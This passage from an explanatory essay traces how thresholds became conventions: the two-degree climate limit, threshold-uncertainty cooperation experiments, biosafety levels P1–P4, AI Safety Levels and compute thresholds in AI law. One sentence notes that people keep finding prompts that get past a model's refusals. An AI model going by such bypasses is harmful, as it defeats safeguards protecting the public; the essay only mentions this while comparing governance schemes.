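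In March 2007, at a summit chaired by Merkel, now chancellor, the leaders repeated the limit and promised to cut the Union's emissions by at least 20 per cent by 2020, or by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. They argued mainly about energy and how to share the work, and no longer disputed the temperature. The 20 per cent cut became binding law in 2009. The Union's decision dividing part of that effort among its members mentions two degrees only in its recitals, which give a law's reasons but impose no duties.

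### From a European number to everyone's

The two-degree target had little support outside Europe. In United Nations discussions between 2005 and 2007, only the European Union proposed figures for a long-term goal. The only others to discuss two degrees were the small island states, which thought it too weak.

The United States resisted the two-degree target. Carbon Brief reports that American diplomats removed references to two degrees from a draft that Merkel had proposed for a summit of the G8, the group of large industrial democracies and Russia. It dates this to 2008, but the G8 summit Merkel hosted was in 2007.

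American policy changed under President Obama. In July 2009 the G8 leaders, meeting in L'Aquila, Italy, recognised a "broad scientific view" that warming should not exceed two degrees. The Major Economies Forum, which also included China, India and Brazil, adopted nearly the same words the next day. China and India would not accept a target of halving global emissions by 2050, so the forum's declaration included a temperature limit but no emissions path.

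Cointe and colleagues explain why the large emerging economies accepted the two-degree limit. China had tried to make energy efficiency the measure of progress but found little support. Many of the poorest countries in its own negotiating bloc wanted a limit of 1.5 degrees, which would have required larger emissions cuts. The European package combined a temperature limit with a greenhouse gas concentration, a year for emissions to peak, and cuts divided between rich and poor countries. The two-degree limit on its own left each government more room to argue about its share.

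In Copenhagen that December, a group of leaders wrote the limit into an accord during the last night of talks. By then, the main draft no longer mentioned carbon dioxide concentrations. The accord recognised "the scientific view" that the rise in temperature should be below two degrees, but gave no baseline or date. Taken literally, it could have meant two degrees above the temperature of 2009, nearly a degree more than the Europeans intended. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and others objected to an agreement made by a small group, and the conference only took note of it.

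The IPCC had avoided recommending a limit because how much harm to accept was a political decision. European ministers wrote in 1996 that they "believed" in two degrees. By 2005 the Commission was writing that "Science tells us" to aim for it, and in 2009 leaders called it the scientific view, though scientists had issued no such view. Officials had grown more confident in attributing the target to science without any new derivation to support it.

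The 2010 Cancún conference reused the accord's phrase about cutting emissions to "hold the increase" below two degrees, and restored the words "above pre-industrial levels". The chair declared the agreements adopted over the objection of Bolivia, which had proposed a one-degree limit. The 2015 Paris Agreement uses similar wording, "holding the increase", but changes the limit to "well below" two degrees. By then the serious dispute was over whether to add 1.5 degrees, and no large group of countries was trying to remove the two-degree limit.

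| Text | Wording on two degrees | Standing in law |
|---|---|---|
| EU environment ministers, 1996 | The Council "believes" in the limit | Political position |
| EU environment programme, 2002 | A long-term objective | Legal act, in force until 2012, but with no enforceable duty to meet the temperature |
| EU heads of government, 2005 and 2007 | Confirm the limit | Political position |
| G8 and Major Economies Forum, 2009 | Recognise a scientific view | Political declaration |
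| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Recognises a scientific view | Political agreement, noted but not adopted |
| Cancún Agreements, 2010 | Cut emissions so as to "hold the increase" | Conference decision, which most lawyers do not treat as binding |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | "Holding the increase" to well below the limit | Treaty, with the figure in the article on its aims |

Even the Paris Agreement wrote two degrees into binding law only as a shared aim. It requires each country to prepare a climate plan, report on it and renew it every five years, but does not divide the two-degree limit among countries. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that governments do not have complete freedom over what they put in their plans, and that the plans taken together should be capable of meeting the agreement's temperature goal.

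### Which kind of anchoring?

The psychological bias is the hardest of the four to find in this record, because official texts do not reveal what delegates privately believed. Some of the evidence fits it, since by 2007, according to Cointe and colleagues, research was placing several kinds of serious harm below two degrees, and the limit did not change. But delegates had other reasons to keep a hard-won number. The alternatives proposed were also 1 and 1.5 degrees, and nobody proposed 1.7 or 2.3. The wheel experiment suggests that estimates would spread around the anchor, but governments moved between a few conspicuous values.

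That pattern supports the view that two degrees served as a focal point. So does the way countries wanting a stricter limit and countries wanting none finally accepted the same figure within six months. By then Europeans had been repeating it for more than a decade, so it was the figure everyone expected everyone else to have heard of.

Incorporation explains the phrasing well. "Hold the increase" passed from Copenhagen to Cancún to Paris, and "scientific view" from L'Aquila to Copenhagen. But incorporation cannot explain why 550 ppm was dropped. The two-degree and 550 ppm limits first appeared in the same sentence, and the 2002 programme contained both. The Union stopped using 550 ppm in its leaders' texts while a law containing it was still in force, so officials were choosing which number to copy.

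The usual explanation for their choice is that temperature is easier to understand than concentration. Most people have a feeling for two degrees, even if a misleading one, and hardly anyone has a feeling for 550 ppm. This is surely part of the reason, but concentration had advantages too. Carbon dioxide mixes evenly through the air, so an observatory in Hawaii can measure its concentration accurately for the whole planet. Concentration also depends more directly than temperature on the emissions that governments control. Climate scientists mostly preferred it as a reference in the 1990s.

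The accuracy of a concentration limit was a drawback for negotiators. Everyone can see when the limit is passed, and it roughly fixes how much carbon the world may still emit, which leads to an argument about who may emit it. It is harder to tell when a temperature limit has been passed, because temperature lags behind emissions and varies from year to year. Two degrees is also compatible with many concentrations, depending on climate sensitivity and on how large a risk of exceeding the target a government will accept.

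Later research also gave 550 ppm such poor odds of meeting the two-degree target that European officials had to lower the concentration or raise the temperature limit. Raising the limit would have meant announcing that they would tolerate more harm, whereas they could replace 550 in technical papers with little public notice. A later European Commission paper kept two degrees and required concentrations of all greenhouse gases combined to stay "well below" 550 ppm. The British think tank IPPR also argued for two degrees as an upper limit, and by the time of the Copenhagen talks it was usually paired with 450 ppm. The calculation above gives 444 ppm for a climate sensitivity of 3 degrees.

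Cointe and colleagues tracked the change by counting terms in a collection of scientific papers, official reports and negotiating texts. Mentions of two degrees and of the main concentrations rose together until about 2007 or 2008, when formal talks on a long-term goal began and mentions of two degrees pulled far ahead. They chose the collection themselves and describe their counting tool as embryonic, so the timing is more reliable than the size of the gap. The timing suggests that the options narrowed when governments had to agree on something, rather than when scientists first studied them.

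Repetition made two degrees a focal point, and its vagueness made it easy for governments to accept. Neither its prominence nor its vagueness gave them much reason to act on it. Economists have studied that separate problem in laboratory experiments.

### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into 40 groups of ten. They did not mention the climate to the students. Each player had €11 to spend on chips, which they could contribute to a common pool. They could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emission cuts, and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody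 would lose money overall.

Every chip in the pool paid five cents to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost a further sum. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. After seeing one another's proposals and pledges, they decided how much to give.

With a known threshold of 150 chips and a known loss of €15, everyone is better off cooperating. If each player gives 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, the cost is €6 each. The pool pays back €7.50 each, and every player ends with €32.50. A player who gives nothing while the other nine give 15 saves €6, but the pool misses the threshold and the player ends with €22.75. Economists call this a coordination game, because contributing is in each player's own interest once they expect the others to contribute.

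In another version the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after the players had contributed. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to a player who stands to lose €15, and the ordinary return adds five cents, so an expensive chip brings its buyer 20 cents for €1. It is worth €2 to the ten players together. The group does best by buying all 200 chips, but each member does better by leaving the expensive ones to others. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

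Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20. They ran ten groups under each combination.

| | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total given | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
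| Only the threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about where the disaster began ruined cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad it would be made no significant difference. Groups facing an unknown threshold announced higher targets than the others but then gave about half of what they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had promised. In each of the two known-threshold groups that failed, a single person gave far less than pledged.

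When players knew the threshold, their most common contribution was exactly 15, an equal share of 150, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the obvious focal point. So a focal point did guide behaviour, but in a game where every player would lose €15 if the group missed the target.

### What follows for a line drawn by agreement

Two degrees resembles the known threshold in that everyone knows the number. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that this is why negotiators wanted "science" to set it. A threshold chosen by politicians would not frighten anyone into keeping a promise, but one found in nature might.

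But a convention does not deter countries the way a known natural threshold would. Governments do not learn where an ice sheet becomes unstable by agreeing on 2.0 degrees. A country deciding whether to spend more on emission cuts is as uncertain about the danger as it was before the agreement, and warming of 2.01 degrees brings no automatic penalty that 1.99 would have avoided. Governments can therefore announce a common target and still be tempted to let others pay for meeting it. Participants in the experiment set ambitious targets but contributed little, and Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in Copenhagen, where pledges fell well short of what the agreed limit required.

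Better science would help groups cooperate only if it narrowed the range of possible tipping points enough. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate if this uncertainty was below a certain level and fail to if it was higher. Their players' behaviour changed sharply around that level.

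The result also depends on the price of the last few chips. Inside the uncertain range, a chip returns 20 cents to its buyer, so even a selfish player gains by buying a cheap one for 10 cents. If cheap chips alone had been enough to reach 200, a group that expected full contributions would have had no reason to stop cooperating. Falling prices for solar power and batteries may therefore do more for cooperation than a more precise limit.

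Ten students with equal money and a single round of decisions also differ greatly from nearly two hundred unequal countries that meet every year. Governments can respond to one another's failures, and voters and courts can hold them to a published number. Even in the laboratory, groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments. Talk of a dangerous limit may have led countries to do more than they would have done about a danger that only increased gradually.

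For a conventional threshold to have the force of the €15 loss, governments have to impose the loss themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so joining is in a country's interest as long as enough others have joined. The Paris Agreement has no such penalty for countries whose emissions are too high for the two-degree target.

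## Tiers: biosafety levels and the AI safety levels modelled on them

A laboratory needs particular doors, cabinets and working practices before it can claim a biosafety tier, whereas a government can endorse the two-degree target without changing anything it does. The four-tier scale took its lasting form in the mid-1970s, when biologists had to choose precautions for organisms that nobody had yet made.

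### Several scales at once

Scientists first reported joining DNA from different species in 1972. Two years later a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international conference. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that 150 people from 15 countries attended.

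American laboratories already had several scales for dangerous organisms. Since 1969 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) had sorted them into four classes of rising hazard, with salmonella in class 2 and Lassa virus in class 4. A fifth class was for organisms that US law kept out of the country. The CDC's safety handbook listed 31 combinations of precautions. The National Cancer Institute had three levels (low, moderate and high) for viruses that cause tumours.

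The Asilomar organisers added a scale of minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reasoned in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that any scale of risk needs a matching scale of containment. They did not argue for four levels over some other number.

The NIH's advisory committee first met the day after the conference, and its work led to the June 1976 guidelines, which set four physical containment levels, P1 to P4. The drafters explained that they stopped at four because nobody could assess the hazards accurately enough to justify finer divisions, and because laboratories could get intermediate degrees of safety by combining the physical levels with a second scale. This is a good argument against 31 levels, but it supports three or five as well as it supports four. The drafters also noted that their levels roughly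 matched the scales already in use. The Cancer Institute's three levels corresponded to P2, P3 and P4, while the CDC's first four classes and the four Asilomar risk levels each corresponded to P1 through P4.

### What the levels required

| Level | Building | Where the work happens | Rules for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary laboratory, open to the public | Open bench | Mouth pipetting allowed but discouraged |
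| P2 | Similar, with a steam steriliser in the building and limited access during experiments | Open bench, or a safety cabinet for work that throws up many airborne droplets | No mouth pipetting, laboratory coats, no children under 12 |
| P3 | Set apart by airlocks or double doors, with air flowing inward and vented outdoors | Safety cabinets for all work in open vessels | Gloves and closed-front clothing, no children under 12 |
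| P4 | Separate building or sealed area, with treatment of exhaust air and liquid waste | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves | Complete change of clothes going in, shower coming out, nobody under 15 |

The second scale graded the host, the organism that received the foreign DNA. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that does not usually settle in a healthy bowel. K-12 counted as EK1 when used with ordinary vectors, the small pieces of DNA that carry a foreign gene into the cell. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the vector until no more than about one cell in a hundred million could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required proof of this in animals, including humans or other primates.

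*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reports that by January 1977 the NIH had certified a handful of EK2 combinations and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. Maxine Singer was a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute and one of the Asilomar organisers.

### One experiment under the 1976 rules

To find a chicken gene, a biologist might cut up all the bird's DNA, insert the mixed fragments into *E. coli* and search the resulting colonies. Biologists called this a "shotgun" experiment, and the guidelines treated it as relatively hazardous because some of the fragments might carry unknown genes. For bird DNA they required P3 and EK2, so the biologist would need a laboratory with inward airflow and an officially certified weakened bacterium.

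She could lower the requirement by purifying the DNA first. If the fragment she wanted made up at least 99 per cent of the sample by weight and she had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, she could go down one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she instead ran the shotgun experiment, isolated a colony and rigorously showed that it was harmless, she could continue with that colony at P2 and EK1.

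The required containment also depended on the animal. Fish or frog DNA needed only P2 and EK2. Primate DNA needed P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, and since no EK3 system existed, in practice it needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories. The committee reasoned that DNA from our nearest relatives was the most likely to carry a virus that infects people, or a gene that works in the human body. Embryos are less likely than adults to carry viruses, so the committee set a lower level for embryonic tissue from some animals.

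This reasoning is a sensible basis for ranking monkeys above birds and birds above frogs, but it doesn't show how far apart the experiments should be, or that birds belong at P3. The trade between the two scales was also a judgement. The rule for purified DNA let a scientist give up one step of either scale. An EK2 host had passed a measured test of survival, but nobody had measured how many organisms a P3 laboratory would let out compared with a P2 one.

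The guidelines also prohibited some work at any level. Scientists could not clone DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, clone the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, deliberately release recombinant organisms, or work on a large scale with recombinants known to make harmful products.

### The evidence behind the assignments

The committee knew a fair amount about how to contain ordinary germs. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) describes a survey, published in 1976, that counted 3,921 laboratory infections. Fewer than a fifth followed a known accident. Researchers suspected that airborne droplets had caused many of the others, which is a reason for cabinets and controlled airflow. These infections seldom spread further. The CDC recorded 109 among its own staff between 1947 and 1973 and found no case of spread to family members or anyone else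 outside the laboratory.

Researchers also had some evidence on whether K-12 and its vectors could survive outside the laboratory. In one test Singer described, someone swallowed about a hundred billion particles of a virus used as a vector, and researchers could detect none in the faeces afterwards.

The committee had no evidence on whether a bacterium carrying chicken DNA would hurt anyone. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they called their classifications "interim assignments" that would need revising up or down with experience. Singer told California legislators in January 1977 that scientists were taking these precautions "in the absence of any demonstration" that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism. The guidelines therefore set containment high, to be lowered only when substantial evidence arrived.

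The committee's membership may also have pushed the levels up. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found that the original committee included no specialists in epidemiology, infectious disease, plant disease or occupational health. It did have one expert on gut bacteria. When specialists in infectious disease joined the debate, they pointed out that making a pathogen takes more than one or two new genes, and that the extra genes usually make a bacterium less likely to survive.

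### Ten litres

At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues proposed defining large-scale work as anything over ten litres of culture, because bigger volumes seemed riskier. They gave no reason for choosing ten litres over five or fifty, though it may have been about as much as an ordinary research laboratory could handle.

In 1976 the ten-litre limit applied only to recombinants that made harmful products, and the committee could grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society. Companies then wanted to grow recombinant bacteria in industrial tanks. The committee was reviewing their applications from September 1979, though it had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. A company needed NIH approval to exceed ten litres, and again for each further increase in the same project.

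By 1984, ten litres had become the threshold above which most recombinant work, harmful or not, needed approval from a local safety committee. An Eli Lilly scientist observed in 1990 that universities could now buy vessels of 14 or 15 litres off the shelf, according to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (1990). Yet ten litres was still the boundary in NIH's 2002 guidelines, whose *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels* sets four further containment levels for work above it.

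### Tests and relaxations

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Most laboratories used K-12, so this conclusion applied to most recombinant DNA research.

Researchers at the NIH also ran a direct test with polyoma, a mouse virus so infectious that even a rare transfer should show up. They put the virus's DNA into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Wallace Rowe, one of the researchers, sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines. Critics read the same research less favourably, objecting early in 1980 that naked polyoma DNA could infect germ-free mice and that recombinant molecules could last four days in sewage and in the human gut. Those findings are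 compatible with the reassuring ones, because the NIH test checked whether the bacterium delivers the virus, while the critics were concerned with what happens if the DNA gets out of the bacterium.

The NIH's first big revision, issued on 22 December 1978, lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. The formal risk-assessment programme came later, with a final plan in September 1979, so this relaxation depended mainly on expert judgement and a few early experiments. Talbot counts revisions roughly every three months from then until August 1982.

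By the spring of 1981 the levels had dropped a long way, and the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that scientists could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest physical and biological levels. About 97 per cent no longer needed federal registration or review. The biologist's experiment with chicken DNA had required P3 and a certified weakened strain in 1976. By 1984 most work with K-12 was exempt from the guidelines, along with an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of all recombinant experiments, so she could probably have done it in an ordinary laboratory without asking anyone.

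Berg and colleagues had expected revisions to raise some containment requirements and lower others, but in general the requirements were lowered, as is likely when they are deliberately set high at the start. The strict early rules delayed some work. Two European groups got about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while American rules prohibited it, and some drug companies had to wait for better facilities. Scientists had by then made millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard. This record supports the decision to relax the rules, although it includes the years when containment was strictest.

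### The scale outlives the assignments

As the NIH moved experiments to lower levels, it kept the four-level scale. In 1984 the CDC and the NIH published a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, with biosafety levels 1 to 4. The text, which the National Research Council reprinted, describes these as parallel to P1 to P4 and consistent with the CDC's older classes.

The new manual covered known germs, so its assignments could be based on decades of infections among laboratory workers, a much better foundation than the conjecture from which the P levels for recombinants had started. Salmonella and hepatitis B virus belong at level 2, tuberculosis bacteria at level 3 because people can catch the disease from the air, and Lassa virus at level 4. A laboratory director could depart from the recommended level when a strain was unusually virulent or a procedure unusually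 risky.

The rules for the levels changed too. In 1976, a scientist working at P1 could suck liquid into a pipette by mouth, but the 1984 manual bans this at every level. A laboratory could therefore stay at the lowest level and still face stricter rules.

The companion scale for biological containment, EK1 to EK3, did less well. By 1984 the NIH guidelines had replaced its three levels with two. The scale had the same authors, date and official backing as P1 to P4, and arguably better measurements. But it described particular strains of one bacterium, and most experiments with that bacterium had become exempt. The physical levels were useful to anyone who worked with anything infectious, because they described rooms.

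About 27 countries adopted guidelines for recombinant DNA, most of them modelled on the American or British ones, according to *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, a study for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Japan's containment measures resembled the NIH's, and it graded experiments partly by how closely the DNA donor was related to humans. In the United States the guidelines were never a national law, and agencies enforced them through research funding (Congressional Research Service, 1982). But Cambridge in Massachusetts, several other towns, and the states of New York and Maryland made them compulsory. The European Union's directive on contained use of genetically modified microorganisms also sorts work into four classes, each with its own containment level.

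A committee can quickly move a pathogen to a different biosafety level by changing one line in a table. Changing the number of levels would have meant relabelling buildings, retraining staff and losing the common terms people used to describe their laboratories to colleagues in other countries. Four levels had become a focal point, much as two degrees did, and laboratories had been built to match them.

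### Britain scores the factors

Britain wrote its own guidelines in 1976, also with four categories of containment. Singer found them somewhat stricter than the American rules at the lower levels and looser at the top, and they did not prohibit any experiment outright.

In 1978 Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group changed the way it assigned experiments. The scheme came from Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist who had been one of the Asilomar organisers. An assessor no longer looked up the animal in a table, and instead estimated three things: access, the chance that an escaped organism would get into a person's body and reach somewhere it could do harm; expression, the chance that the foreign gene would make its product there; and damage, the chance that the product would hurt the person. Multiplying the three gave a score:

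risk = access × expression × damage

The estimates usually went in steps of a thousand. An experiment rated at one in a thousand on each of the three factors would score one in a billion. If the scientist switched to a weakened host that cut access to one in a million, the score would fall to one in a trillion, and the required containment might be lowered too.

This was a better way to reason about an unfamiliar experiment. The calculation included weakened hosts directly, so it needed no separate EK scale and no arbitrary conversion between scales. A scientist who disagreed with an assignment could say which factor was wrong and offer evidence, and chicken DNA no longer ranked above frog DNA simply because of the animal it came from. The method's weakness is that it makes guesses look like measurements. If each of the three factors is ten times too low, the product is a thousand times too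 low. Multiplying them also assumes that the three chances are independent.

Britain changed how it assigned work to laboratories but kept the form of the scale. The final score still had to correspond to a category of laboratory, and there were still four main categories.

The advisory group was disbanded early in 1984, and a committee of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, took over its work. UNIDO reports that all but one of the group's advisory notes remained in effect. British guidance still used the access, expression and damage method in the 1990s, but the method spread much less widely than the four levels did.

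### AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as a model that could give instructions for a biological weapon, but only ones that were too unreliable to be useful or that a search engine could also have found. Anthropic placed its own models at the time in ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined and promised to define ASL-4 before the definition was needed.

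The P1 to P4 scale could describe its top level in detail because such laboratories already existed for the worst known diseases, whereas Anthropic was extending a scale to AI systems that did not yet exist and safeguards that nobody had designed.

A level in the 2023 policy described both the model and the precautions. Biologists classify the organism and the precautions separately, so Lassa virus is a class 4 organism and is handled in a level 4 laboratory. Anthropic made a similar separation in October 2024, using "capability thresholds" to describe what a model could do and an ASL to describe the standard of protection it needed. That standard covered both keeping thieves from copying the model and keeping customers from misusing it.

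Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although it had not confirmed this. The NIH had followed the same rule in 1976, when it set containment high in the absence of evidence. Earlier in May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against some of the most capable insiders. This loosened the level's requirements without changing its number, whereas the mouth pipetting change had tightened them.

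The third version of the policy, in February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's promise to hold back models on its own until adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It gave more weight to a public roadmap of planned safeguards and regular risk reports, and less to levels it had still to define. OpenAI also changed its scale, reducing the four levels it set in 2023 (low, medium, high and critical) to high and critical in 2025. In AI, the scale itself has been about as changeable as the assignments to its levels, perhaps because changing it does not require rebuilding laboratories.

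The comparison with biosafety is closest for recombinant DNA research in 1976, when scientists had to choose precautions before they knew what they had made. Developers who train large models also can't list every capability in advance. Guarding a model against theft resembles physical containment. Training it to refuse dangerous requests is a little like weakening the bacterium, except that people keep finding prompts that get past a model's refusals, a problem that K-12 doesn't have.

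The comparison is weaker when it comes to the purpose of the work. A level 4 laboratory is built to keep Lassa virus inside, whereas an AI company trains a model so that millions of people can use it. Most of the company's protections therefore have to work after release. Containment in the biologist's sense applies only to the stored model, which a thief could copy perfectly and run anywhere with enough computers.

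The two systems also differ in who oversees them. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that the NIH was supervising research it was also meant to promote, and suggested that another agency might do the job better. But the NIH set rules for other people's laboratories, held public meetings and could withdraw their grants. Anthropic writes its own levels, decides which one its models need and can amend the standard before having to meet it.

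Evidence of safety also accumulates differently for AI models than for bacterial strains. K-12 in 1982 was the same strain that the Falmouth specialists had judged harmless in 1977, so each year without an incident was a further reason to relax the rules for it. AI companies replace their models within months, usually with more capable ones, so the safety record of one model may not apply to the next.

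## Triggers: the 10^25 and 10^26 compute lines in AI law

Anthropic decides for itself which safety level its models need, but a government that wants to bind every developer needs a test that outsiders can apply, preferably before the model exists. American and European lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute as that test, and their two thresholds entered law or policy between October 2023 and June 2024.

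### Where 10^26 came from

One of the earliest proposals used a different unit, "bit operations". In April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, spoke to a Senate subcommittee about AI and defence. He suggested making companies report large chip clusters, training runs and models, and gave 10^27 bit operations as an example of a large run (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

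Matheny did not define a "bit operation". American export rules for chips multiply each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a 16-bit operation counts as 16. By that convention, his 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits or 1.25 × 10^26 at 8 bits, already close to the later threshold of 10^26. The laws that followed count every operation equally, regardless of bit length.

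The figure of 10^26 appeared that July in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which discussed how a regulator might define a frontier model, meaning a highly capable general model that might severely endanger the public. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote that they had no "definite recommendation" and listed several options. The simplest was to cover any general model trained with more than some amount of computation, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. They also suggested exempting all models below "(say)" the same figure, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. According to a footnote, that much computation would cost nearly $100 million or more.

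They put the line high because, as far as they could tell, no general model of the time had the dangerous abilities that worried them, so a line above all existing models would exempt only models that seemed safe. But they also wrote that nobody had a rigorous way to predict which planned models would be dangerous. Their evidence would have supported a line at 5 × 10^25 or 10^27 just as well.

Anderljung and colleagues also suggested using a formula to lower the threshold automatically, because better algorithms would get more ability out of the same computation. Some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation in a similar way. The American order, the European act and California's statute all use a fixed number that must be changed deliberately.

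On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked on technology policy at the White House, proposed to the Senate that developers of the most powerful models be required to protect them from theft. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) said that this requirement could begin at 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He cited no study for the number. Six weeks later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included the same number.

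RAND contributed to that order. Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny citing a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that contains the threshold. A RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was accusing the administration of using AI policy for censorship, so his letter is not a neutral account. He also overstated RAND's influence by claiming that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back unsafe models, while the order mainly required companies to report on them. RAND's advice is still the most direct documented link between the July appendix and the White House, though nobody has shown that Alstott took his figure from the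 appendix.

### The order of October 2023

Companies above the line had to report to the government any training they were doing or planning, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, the Korean War-era law that Matheny had suggested using in April.

The 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce worked out which models were dangerous enough to report. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) reported that Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, thought experts did not know how to make such a definition. The biologists at Asilomar had also called their containment assignments interim, but they expected experiments to replace them.

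Officials explained where they had set the threshold, but not why crossing it would be dangerous. One told reporters that it would "not catch any system currently on the market", according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Scharre, who also attended a briefing, told TIME that an official there said the aim was to exclude current models and cover the next generation.

GPT-4 mattered most for this purpose. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the 10^26 line arbitrary, lists it at 2.2 × 10^25 operations, so the American line was about four and a half times higher. Training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest models would pass the line about 13 months after GPT-4. That fits the official's description of a rule for the next generation, though it took somewhat longer. In April 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, *Trends in Frontier AI Model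 Count* (2025) counted two publicly available models above 10^26.

A round power of ten slightly above the largest existing model is a sensible threshold for a reporting rule because it limits paperwork and gives officials some warning. But the number depends on the state of the industry in 2023, and the same method would have produced a lower one if the order had been written in 2021.

The order had a second, lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses. Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow models from their definition and suggested more targeted rules for them. These included models that optimise how virulent a pathogen is. A separate threshold for biological models is one way to write such a rule. The order gives no reason for setting it exactly a thousand times lower than the general one.

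Some news reports got the unit wrong. CIO Dive and an Associated Press story on ABC News, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A machine that fast would be a million times more powerful than the computing clusters that companies had to report under the same order.

### Europe's lower line

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. This was a little under half the estimate for GPT-4, so the law covered at least one model already in use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had suggested starting at the level of the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. *Data-Centric AI Governance* puts Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24 operations, so the EU threshold falls between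 those two models.

Europe chose to supervise the best of this small group of models at once, while the United States chose to wait for their successors. Both had to rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute, because most well-known developers do not publish the figure. If the estimate for GPT-4 were more than 2.2 times too high, the model would fall below the European line.

The European act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations in order to catch models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Those capabilities rise as the industry advances, but the threshold stays the same. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was among the best in the world in 2023 and is far from the best in 2026, yet the presumption still applies to it.

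According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission added a lower threshold in its July 2025 guidelines. A model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose only above 10^23 operations. The American biological threshold is the same figure but serves a different purpose.

### What the numbers cost in 2024

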